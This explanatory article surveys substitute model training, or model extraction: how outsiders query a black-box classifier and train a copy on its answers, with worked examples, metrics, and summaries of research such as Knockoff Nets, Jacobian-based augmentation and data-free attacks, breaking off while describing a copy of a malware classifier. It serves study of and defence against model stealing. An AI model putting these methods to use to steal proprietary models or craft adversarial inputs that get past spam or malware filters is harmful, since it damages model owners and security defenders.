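# Substitute model training: copying a model by learning from its answers

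## What does it mean to copy a model by training a substitute?

Substitute model training is a method for copying a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. Someone sends inputs to the model, records its answers, and trains a new model on the recorded pairs until the new model gives much the same answers. Most of the research comes from computer security, where the method is considered a form of *model stealing*, also called *model extraction*. The training step is older, and companies also use it legitimately to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

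### A model seen from outside

A classifier that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes a picture and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. It is a function $f: X \to Y$, where $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $Y$ is the set of possible answers. If the pictures are grey and measure 28 by 28 pixels, each input is a list of 784 brightness values. Some classifiers return only the predicted class, a *hard label* such as 7. Others return *confidence scores*, here ten probabilities that add up to one. The scores give more information than the hard label, which is only the class with the highest score.

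The classifier consists of an architecture and a set of parameters. The *architecture* is the form of the model, such as whether it is a neural network or a decision tree, how many layers it has, and how they connect. The designer chooses it before training. The *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers on labelled examples come close to the right ones. Two digit classifiers with the same architecture can behave differently because they learned from different pictures. Classifiers with quite different architectures can also return the same label for every picture anyone has tried on them, and copying a model by training a substitute depends on this.

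In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On that view, a copy that reproduces the mapping has the same knowledge, whatever its parameters. They observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model's form could change while the knowledge stays the same.

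Many owners never release their models. The owner of the digit classifier, for example, might keep it on a private server, let customers send pictures over the internet, and charge for the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that such interfaces usually let customers send inputs and receive outputs, but don't reveal the model's architecture or parameters. These customers have *black-box access*. The model behind the interface is the *target model*, $f$. A *query* is one input together with the answer it gets, and the *query budget* is the number of queries a person makes or the most they can make. The person uses the queries to train a *substitute model*, $g$, to behave like the target.

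*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) formally describes the procedure as collecting pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$ through the interface and training the substitute on them. Ordinary training would use each picture's true label as $y_i$, but the copier uses the target's answer $f(x_i)$, whether or not it is correct. The target therefore serves as a *labelling oracle*, a source that returns a label for any input it receives. If the target labels a badly written 4 as a 9, the copier's training set records a 9.

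Papers also use other names for the target and the substitute. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists "victim", "secret" and "mentor" model for the target, and "surrogate", "knockoff", "clone" and "student" for the substitute.

### Doing the task well, or giving the same answers

Copying a model can mean training a substitute that does the target's task at least as well as the target does, or training one that gives the target's answers, including the wrong ones. These aims conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) bases its classification of attacks on this distinction.

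Take $N$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big).$$

Accuracy is how often the substitute's answers are correct, and fidelity is how often they match the target's. The following table gives invented answers from a target and two substitutes on ten test pictures.

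| Picture | True digit | Target $f$ | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The target labels eight of the ten pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Substitute A labels nine correctly (90% accuracy) but matches the target on only eight, so its fidelity is 80%. The two disagree on picture 5, which only A gets right, and on picture 8, where they give different wrong answers. Substitute B labels only seven correctly (70% accuracy) but matches the target on nine (90% fidelity), because it repeats both of the target's errors and adds one of its own. A is therefore the better choice for reading digits, while B is better for predicting what the target will do.

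How far can the two measures drift apart? Simple counting gives the limits. If the target has accuracy $a$ and the substitute has accuracy $b$, then

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{Fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

The lower limit holds because both models must be right, and hence agree, on at least a share $a + b - 1$ of the inputs. The upper limit holds because exactly one of them is right on at least a share $|a - b|$, and there they disagree. Two models that each classify digits with 99% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 98% of the test pictures, even if neither copied the other. So high fidelity on an easy task is weak evidence of copying. On a hard task, where both models are right 60% of the time, fidelity can lie anywhere from 20% to 100%, so a high value is much stronger evidence.

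A practical advantage of fidelity is that measuring it doesn't require the true labels. As Oliynyk and colleagues point out, the target supplies the answers to compare with, so one can compute fidelity on any inputs. But the result depends on which inputs are used. For that reason, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reported disagreement both on test data resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space. For a digit classifier, the random inputs would look like grey static. A substitute could match the target closely on real digits and hardly at all on static, but the mismatch on static wouldn't matter for most purposes.

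The third standard measure concerns *adversarial examples*. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Suppose an attacker starts from $M$ pictures on which both models give the correct label, and alters each $x_i$ into an $x_i'$ that the substitute misreads. *Transferability* is the share of those altered pictures that the target misreads too:

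$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big), \quad \text{where } g(x_i') \neq g(x_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

If 50 altered digits make the substitute fail and 40 of them also make the target fail, transferability is 80%. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues complain in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) that many papers on adversarial examples report only this figure. It cannot replace the other two measures, because a substitute might share the target's weaknesses and still be mediocre at reading digits.

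### Why anyone does it

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to stop paying for its answers. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, a copier who made 50,000 queries would spend $25, plus the one-off cost of training the substitute. Every picture after that would cost only the electricity to run it. The owner, who may have planned to recover the cost of training the original through years of small charges, loses the customer.

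A copier can also compete with the owner. Jagielski and colleagues note that finding a good architecture and training procedure often costs more than the final training run, and that collecting data is also expensive. A competitor who learns from the target's answers skips part of that work. A copier with either of these motives wants an accurate substitute, and benefits if it corrects some of the target's mistakes.

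Other people want the copy because they can inspect its parameters. Most methods for making adversarial examples involve calculating how a model's output shifts as each pixel changes, which requires the parameters. An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can use the substitute's to work out the alteration, then try it on the target. Attackers can also use a substitute to help infer whether a particular record was in the target's training data, or to get past a filter that detects spam or malware. Researchers can use a copy in the same way to test a system's robustness. For these uses, fidelity and transferability matter, and a substitute that improves on the target is, if anything, less useful.

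### What a substitute does not recover

Substitute training approximates the target's behaviour without recovering its actual parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish this kind of model stealing from attacks on exact properties (parameters, architecture, training settings). Attackers can sometimes work out exact parameters by solving equations built from the model's answers. *Side-channel* attacks infer internal details from the machine's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing or memory cache. They require some access to the hardware or software on which the model runs, which a customer using the model over the internet normally lacks.

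Jagielski and colleagues show that an outsider can never single out the owner's own parameters from the model's answers, no matter how many queries they make, because different parameters can give the same answers. In many neural networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer of the network unchanged. The most an outsider could hope for is *functional equivalence*, meaning $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$.

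In the worst case, even matching a model's output on every input is impractical. Researchers have constructed two-layer networks, $3k$ neurons wide, that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy exactly, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can have. With 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so a network only 30 neurons wide would take about $10^{24}$ queries. These networks were designed to be hard to copy, with an output that differs from zero only in a tiny part of the input space, so the result does not show that a working digit classifier is nearly as hard. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) is part of a line of work that has recovered small networks almost perfectly. Still, the worst-case result explains why people who train substitutes settle for agreement on the inputs they care about.

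### The same step with the owner's consent

*Knowledge distillation* trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models, and credits Hinton's group with the form now generally used. In an experiment by Hinton's group on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the group also trained the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities, its errors fell to 74.

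Substitute training has the same training step as distillation, with the target as the teacher and the substitute as the student. The two differ in consent, and often in access. The distiller usually owns the teacher or has permission to use it, and commonly has the original training data too. Some variants of distillation also train the student to match the teacher's hidden layers, which an outsider cannot do. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that distillation methods can be used for model stealing when they require only the teacher's outputs and train the student after the teacher is finished. Hinton's original method nearly meets both conditions, but it also sets a parameter of the teacher's output layer, which an outside customer normally cannot do.

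The technique is the same in both cases, so model owners object to its use without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies apply to their own models, and accuses three competitors of using it on Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the same distinction in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

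### From spam filters to a research field

In security, this work began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked what a spammer could learn about a filter by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones got through. They studied linear filters, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total passes a threshold. They showed how to recover the weights when the features vary continuously. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the features of the blocked one, one at a time, towards those of the accepted one until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then works out the weight of every other feature from how far it has to move to change the decision again.

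A filter that only checks whether each word is present or absent is harder to copy, and Lowd and Meek gave up on recovering one. Their spammer instead looks for a message that gets through with as few changed words as possible. They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the spammer changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and in no successful run more than 50% more. The typical number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never got started, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

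Lowd and Meek contributed the setting, in which an outsider can only query the classifier, and counted how many queries an attack takes. They did not train a substitute. They wrote that the adversary's goal is "not to perfectly model the classifier", and a spammer does not need a copy of the spam filter. Training a model on the answers came eleven years later, with Tramèr's group and with Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

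The field grew quickly after that. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues covers more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, nearly all from 2016 or later, and substitute training is by far the largest group of attacks. The survey leaves out papers that only use a stolen model as a step towards another attack, so the count is, if anything, low. Two years later, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. They judged the work on other kinds of model too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

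## How are the target's answers turned into a training set?

Much of the variety in those 97 papers is in how the copier chooses the inputs. The rest of the procedure is ordinary supervised learning, except that the target labels the data instead of a person.

### From stored answers to a trained substitute

To copy the digit classifier, the copier might send it 10,000 pictures and store each one with the classifier's answer, ignoring any labels the pictures came with. The copier then trains the substitute on most of the resulting pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$ and keeps the rest, perhaps 1,000, for testing.

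Next the copier chooses what kind of model to use as the substitute. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that one set of stored answers can train and test any number of candidates. In their *extract-and-test* approach, the copier fits each candidate to the stored answers, measures how often it agrees with the target on the pairs kept for testing, and picks the best. Trying a bad candidate takes computing time but no further queries.

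Training adjusts the substitute's parameters in small steps that lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the substitute's answers are from the recorded ones. For classifiers the usual loss is *cross-entropy*. Write $g_k(x)$ for the probability that the substitute gives to class $k$ on input $x$, and $n$ for the number of training pairs. If the target returns hard labels, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log g_{f(x_i)}(x_i).$$

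Only the probability of the recorded class matters here, and the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches one on every picture. If the target returns confidence scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes, the loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\,\log g_k(x_i).$$

The loss weights each class by the target's score for it and is lowest when the substitute's probabilities equal the target's. A hard label is the special case in which one score is 1 and the others are 0.

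Suppose the target gives three classes the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a picture, while the substitute gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the copier sees only the label, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and training keeps pushing the first probability towards 1. If the copier sees the scores, the loss is about 0.94, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.90 when the substitute's scores match the target's. The substitute therefore also learns the target's uncertainty between particular classes, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, by a factor of about 100 in one of Tramèr's comparisons.

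A large substitute can memorise its training pairs, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it matches the target. The copier therefore computes fidelity on the pairs kept for testing. With 1,000 test pairs and 95% agreement, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 95% copy from a 90% one. Tramèr's group used 10,000 random inputs to measure agreement over the whole input space and found that this gave stable figures.

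### A worked example with eight points

Suppose a target takes two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 10. It answers "yes" when $u + v > 8$ and "no" otherwise. The copier doesn't know this rule and starts with eight queries.

| $u$ | $v$ | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 6 | no |
| 3 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 4 | no |
| 7 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 6 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 5 | yes |

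The substitute will be a straight line with "no" on one side and "yes" on the other. Many lines fit all eight answers. To keep the arithmetic short, we use a linear support vector machine's rule instead of minimising cross-entropy, and choose the line through the middle of the widest gap between the two groups. Every "no" has $u \le 3$ and every "yes" has $u \ge 7$, so the widest gap is a vertical strip and the line is $u = 5$.

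This substitute gets all eight training points right and ignores $v$. The square of possible inputs has area 100, and the substitute disagrees with the target over an area of 27, so its fidelity on evenly spread inputs is 73%.

For the ninth query, the copier picks a point on the substitute's line, where the substitute favours neither answer, such as $(5, 6)$. The target answers "yes". The widest gap is now between the "no" at $(3, 4)$ and the edge joining the "yes" points $(5, 6)$ and $(7, 2)$, and the line through its middle is $2u + v = 13$. This answer tilts the substitute towards the target's diagonal and raises its fidelity to 87.5%. If the copier then tries $(2, 9)$, which lies on the new line, the target again answers "yes", and the substitute becomes $7u + 5v = 50$, with a fidelity of about 94%.

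If the copier had instead used the ninth query on $(9, 9)$, the target would also have answered "yes", but the line would have stayed at $u = 5$. This is because the substitute already classified that point correctly, and the point is far from the line.

The calculation did not use the true classes, so the substitute would move in the same way even if the target were wrong at $(5, 6)$ and the right answer were "no". Its fidelity would rise by the same amount, and it would also be wrong at $(5, 6)$.

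### A labeller that will answer anything

The copier in this example was doing *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled instead of taking whatever data is available. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that the labeller, or oracle, is generally a human expert who supplies the true answer. Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers look for ways to learn a task from as few labels as possible. A copier who pays for each query also wants to use as few labels as possible.

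*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) starts from this parallel and distinguishes two forms of active learning. In *PAC ("probably approximately correct") active learning*, examples come from the real distribution of the data, and the learner only chooses which of them to have labelled. In *query synthesis*, the learner can invent any input. Invented inputs suit a human labeller badly, since an expert can't sensibly say which digit a square of grey static shows, but a digit classifier will return a digit anyway. Chandrasekaran's group therefore considers query synthesis the better description of a copier's position. It also requires no assumption about what data the copier has.

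Their simplest example shows how many queries a copier can save by choosing them. Suppose the target answers "no" below some unknown threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it, and the copier wants to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the copier queries random points, the number of queries grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so it needs a thousand or more. If it always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval, it halves the interval each time and finishes after ten queries. For a linear classifier with $d$ features, choosing the queries reduces the growth from roughly $d/\varepsilon$ to roughly $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, under certain assumptions about the distribution of inputs.

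In their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues could extract most linear two-class models with about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. They also modified the adaptive method that Tramèr's group introduced, and reported that their version was 5 to 224 times more efficient on support vector machines with curved boundaries.

An expert's mistakes are noise to a learner who wants the truth, and a second expert might correct them, but the target's mistakes are part of the function the copier wants. If the substitute is of a type that can express that function, learning theory calls this the *realizable* case, meaning that the labels contain no errors and some setting of the substitute's parameters would fit them all.

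### Retraining near the boundary

Tramèr's group turned to training on answers when they asked what a copier could do against a service that returned only labels. Without scores, their equation-solving attacks no longer worked. They tried three ways of choosing the queries and in each case trained a model of the same type as the target on the results:

- *Uniform retraining* draws all the inputs at random from the whole input space.
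- *Line-search retraining* takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, which yields points close to the target's boundary.
- *Adaptive retraining* spreads the query budget over several rounds. The first batch is random. After each batch the copier trains a substitute, finds points near the substitute's own boundary, where it is least certain, and makes those the next batch.

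The ninth and tenth queries in the worked example were each a one-query round of adaptive retraining. The group tested the three strategies on models it had trained on public datasets, such as census records and small images of digits.

| Type of target | Average queries | Agreement with the target | Did choosing queries help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 827 | over 99% | Yes, adaptive retraining most |
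| Softmax regression, several classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% | Adaptive retraining did, line search did not |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 2,050 | over 99% | Yes, adaptive retraining most |
| Neural network | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data, 98.24% on random inputs | Hardly |

The neural networks were harder to copy. They averaged only about 1,080 parameters but still took roughly a hundred queries per parameter, and choosing queries near the boundary gave little benefit over drawing them at random. The researchers expected neural networks to be harder because their boundaries are curved, and a copier may need many points to trace them. They also doubted that an attack with an even larger budget would save money compared with paying for the service. The large savings from active learning in these early papers come from simple models and may not carry over to networks with millions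 of parameters.

### Growing a training set from a hundred pictures

Papernot and colleagues faced the same problem with larger inputs. They wanted adversarial examples, so they needed a substitute whose decision boundaries were close to the target's, even if it was mediocre at classifying digits. They first used Gaussian noise as queries, but the substitutes failed to learn, which they attributed to noise not resembling the inputs the target was built for. Random inputs had worked for Tramèr's group, but on models with at most 112 features, and a 28-by-28 image has 784.

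Their solution starts from a small set $S_0$ of real pictures and grows it in rounds. In each round the copier has the target label every picture in the current set, trains the substitute from scratch on the results, and then uses the substitute to make new pictures. For each picture $x$ in the set, the copier computes how the substitute's score for the label $f(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change form one row of a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian*, and the method is known as *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. The copier keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ in that direction:

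$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial g_{f(x)}(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

The new pictures are added to the old ones, so the set doubles in each round. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and brightness running from 0 to 1, each pixel changes by a tenth of the full range. The substitute should give the altered picture an even higher score for the same class. If the target gives it a different label, the copier has found a direction in which the two models disagree, and the next round of training can correct the substitute.

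The main test was against MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers and answered queries with labels only. Papernot's group uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing how it worked. The group then built one substitute from 150 MNIST test pictures and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

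| Round | Size of the hand-drawn set | Accuracy of the hand-drawn substitute | Accuracy of the MNIST substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19% | 25% |
| 1 | 200 | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 400 | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 800 | 37% | 75% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 57% | 79% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 67% | 81% |

A substitute's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer to the target. Neither substitute was accurate enough to be worth using to read digits, but MetaMind's model misread 84.24% of the test pictures the group altered to fool the first and 78.72% of those altered to fool the second. On a traffic-sign classifier, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy, or better.

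Because the training set doubles each round, starting from 100 pictures and running ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. The group cut this to 3,600 by extending only a random sample of 400 pictures per round after the first three rounds. They also found it helped to switch the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, so that some steps lower the substitute's score for the label and move the picture towards the boundary. After nine rounds, a substitute trained with the plain method gave the same label as a locally trained target on 78% of test pictures. Switching the sign raised this to 89%, and adding the random sampling lowered it to 83%.

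The method was not designed to produce a working replacement for the target, but researchers later judged it by that standard. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) considers its success limited to small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made this way classify much less accurately than those from other attacks, because the method aims at the target's decision boundaries. Making a working replacement requires more varied inputs than a hundred pictures and their altered versions can provide.

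### Where the queries come from

In their 2025 paper, Oliynyk and colleagues sort query data into four kinds by how closely it resembles the target's training data. For a classifier that reads facial expressions, *original data* would be photographs from the target's own training set or from the same distribution. *Problem-domain data* would be other photographs of faces, perhaps taken in different lighting or showing people of other ages. *Non-problem-domain data* would be pictures of anything else, such as lorries and fruit. *Artificial data* would be inputs that the copier generates instead of real photographs. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that they compared, only four used problem-domain data, although a real copier could often find some. Each of the other kinds appeared in at least 15.

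The target's original training data is the easiest to learn from, but it is usually private and so the hardest to get. Unrelated pictures, such as lorries and fruit, are free. They also work, though it seems odd that a substitute could learn anything about faces from a facial-expression classifier's answers to pictures of lorries.

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Copycat CNN*. They reasoned from adversarial examples, which show that a network's decisions extend well beyond the kind of input it learned from. A network trained to sort faces into seven expressions will assign one of those expressions to a picture of a lorry. The label shows which side of the network's decision boundaries the picture falls on, even though it is meaningless as a description of the lorry. With enough varied pictures, the labels might trace the boundaries closely enough for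 another network to learn them.

The group collected about 3.4 million pictures from ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, two large public collections of everyday photographs, and discarded the original labels. They used the same pictures against three targets: one for facial expressions, one for general objects, and one for pedestrian crossings in satellite images. Each target returned only hard labels. Target and copy both used the VGG-16 architecture, which made comparison easier. The group started the copy from pre-trained weights and gave it a new final layer with one output for each of the target's classes.

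Every copy trained on unrelated pictures alone reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance. When the group trained the copies further on a smaller set of pictures from the problem domain, again with the target's labels, they reached at least 98.6%. The group also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, and reached at least 97.3% of its performance. These figures are ratios, so if a target is right 90% of the time, a copy with 93.7% of its performance is right about 84% of the time. The ratios don't show how often a copy repeats its target's particular mistakes, so they are evidence about accuracy more than about fidelity.

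The result was striking in 2018, and it answers the question about lorries fairly well. The copies were trained on no pictures chosen for their facial expressions, and their training labels came only from the target. But the copier had two advantages. The copy started from a pre-trained model, so it did not have to learn to recognise edges, textures and shapes from the target's answers. The query budget was also large: 3.4 million queries would cost about $1,700 at Google's minimum price in 2016.

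A year later, Orekondy and colleagues introduced *Knockoff Nets*. In the set-up described by *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the copier doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. The copier sends a selection of ImageNet pictures, receives the full list of probabilities for each, and trains a pre-trained network on the pairs. The targets included classifiers for 256 kinds of object, 200 species of bird, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease, according to the datasets listed in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). Random, publicly available pictures were enough to make a working copy of such models, with thousands of queries where *Copycat CNN* had used millions. Part of the difference probably comes from the probabilities, since *Copycat CNN* had only labels. A separate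 team later confirmed that the method worked on five complex targets.

Knockoff Nets also has an adaptive version, which learns during the attack which pictures are worth sending. It gives each query a reward. One possible reward is the substitute's loss, which leads the copier to send more pictures of the kind on which the two models still differ. As in adaptive retraining, the next queries depend on where the substitute is weak, but the copier picks from existing photographs instead of constructing points on a boundary.

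### Queries made from nothing

A copier can also do without photographs. In *data-free* extraction, a third model, the *generator*, turns random numbers into pictures and learns during the attack which pictures are useful. The best-known versions are MAZE, by Kariyappa and colleagues, and DFME, by Truong and colleagues. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and produces a picture $G(z)$, to which both target and substitute respond. Training then pulls in two directions:

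$$\min_{g}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,d\big(f(G(z)),\, g(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two answers are and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random $z$. The copier adjusts the generator to make pictures on which the models disagree, and adjusts the substitute to remove the disagreement. As the substitute improves, the generator has to find new places where it fails. The pictures don't need to look like anything. *D-ADD* also mentions a variant that looks for inputs on which the model is highly confident.

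This takes many queries because of the generator. Improving it in the usual way requires calculating how the target's answer changes with each pixel, which the copier can't do without the target's parameters. MAZE and DFME instead estimate the change by sending the target a picture and a slightly altered version of it, then comparing the answers. Each comparison tests only one of the thousands of directions in which a picture can vary, so the estimates are rough and the copier needs many of them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts the number of queries in the millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

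So data-free extraction is useful mainly when suitable real inputs are impossible to find. This is rarely true for photographs, since the Knockoff Nets and *Copycat CNN* experiments showed that almost any large collection will do. The method is more interesting in theory, because a copier who starts with no data can have learned the task only from the target.

### How much did the target contribute?

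That last point matters for all the other kinds of query data. A copier who already has 10,000 photographs of faces could pay people to label them and train a facial-expression classifier without querying the target. If that classifier would be nearly as good as one trained on the target's answers, querying the target does little more than save the copier some labelling work.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that this describes much of the literature. It starts from the parallel Chandrasekaran's group drew between copying a model and active learning. If the parallel holds, a method that copies a neural network with about a thousand queries should also be able to train one from about a thousand labels. Active learning researchers are just as free to choose their examples, but they report less impressive results. Another example is the reported extraction of a language model that classifies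 sentences by sentiment, which took around 2,000 queries. The paper concludes that the reported success is mostly due to the data the copier started with, and recommends studying copiers who start with little or none.

The objection is strongest for original data, where the copier's inputs already contain much of what the target learned from. It is weaker for unrelated pictures. A picture of a lorry has no correct facial expression label, so whatever the copy learned about the boundaries between expressions must have come from the target's answers. Even then, pre-training accounts for some of the copy's performance. As a control for problem-domain data, *Copycat CNN* trained one network on a set of pictures with their original labels and another on the same pictures with the target's labels, so any difference between the two networks is due to the labels. The copy's performance alone doesn't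 show how much it learned from the target's answers and how much from the data.

Some experiments still test the easy case, where the copier queries the target with data from the target's original dataset. Few outsiders would have this data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, divides each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the copier's queries and 20% for testing. It uses two attacks from the 2010s, Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling and the plain method of querying a target and training on its scores.

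## What must the inputs and outputs of the two models have in common?

In the experiments described so far, the substitute accepted the same kind of input as its target and chose among the same answers. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues call this the main condition for substitute training. Under this "syntactical input-output correspondence", the substitute must accept inputs in the target's format and return outputs in the target's representation. For example, a substitute for the digit classifier must take a 28-by-28 grey picture and return one of ten digits, but the copier can choose how it gets from the picture to the digit.

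Papernot and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the attacker knew nothing about the target's layers or training data, but must have partial knowledge of what the target takes in, such as images or text, and what it returns, such as a class. They thought this was also enough to choose a sensible type of substitute. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, restates their method and states explicitly that the substitute should comply with the target's expected input and output. A paying customer already knows both, because nobody can use a service without knowing what to send and how to read the reply.

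### The requirement applies to the whole system

Many substitutes that work seem to break this condition if it is read literally, but a copier can meet it by adding a *conversion step*, a fixed transformation placed before or after the substitute. For example, networks pre-trained on photographs often take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a copier using one to copy a classifier of small grey digits would first convert the digits to that format.

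Suppose the target is a function $f: X \to Y$, and the substitute is a function $g: U \to V$ with formats of its own. The copier adds an input conversion $a: X \to U$ and an output conversion $b: V \to Y$, and runs the three in sequence:

$$x \;\longmapsto\; a(x) \;\longmapsto\; g(a(x)) \;\longmapsto\; b\big(g(a(x))\big).$$

The wrapped system $b \circ g \circ a$ takes an element of $X$ to an element of $Y$, as the target does, which is all that is required. The requirement applies only to the wrapped system, so the model $g$ inside it can use any format for which suitable conversions exist.

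For the digits, $a$ could turn a 28-by-28 grey picture into a 224-by-224 colour picture without losing any information, by enlarging each pixel into an 8-by-8 block and copying its grey value into the red, green and blue channels. If the pre-trained network scores 1,000 kinds of everyday object, its outputs must also be reduced to ten. A fixed $b$ could assign 100 of the 1,000 outputs to each digit and add up their scores, and training would adjust the network to fit that assignment. Copiers usually take the simpler approach of replacing the last layer with a new one that has ten outputs. If the layer below supplies 2,048 numbers, the old last layer has 2,049,000 parameters and the new one has 20,490. The new layer is part of $g$ because the copier trains it on the target's answers, whereas $a$ and $b$ stay fixed.

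If conversions are allowed, the two models' inputs and outputs need little in common. Almost any model can be wrapped to fit almost any interface if the copier accepts the information lost in conversion. The useful question is usually how much a given conversion loses, and an experiment on malware shows that the loss can be small.

### Programs converted into pictures

In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) copied a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and labels it benign or malicious. They wanted to use Inception V3, a network pre-trained on photographs, as the substitute. Their copier knows only that the target accepts Windows programs and returns one of the two labels.

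The input conversion turns each program into a picture. It lays the bytes out along a *Hilbert curve*, a folded line that fills a square in such a way that bytes close together in the program stay close together in the picture. Ali and Eshete tried two ways of colouring it. One gives each byte a colour according to its value. The other colours each region by its *entropy*, a measure of how varied the bytes are:

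$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{256} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the region that have the $i$-th possible value. A region that repeats one byte has an entropy of 0 and comes out black. A region in which all 256 values are equally common has the maximum of 8 and comes out bright pink.

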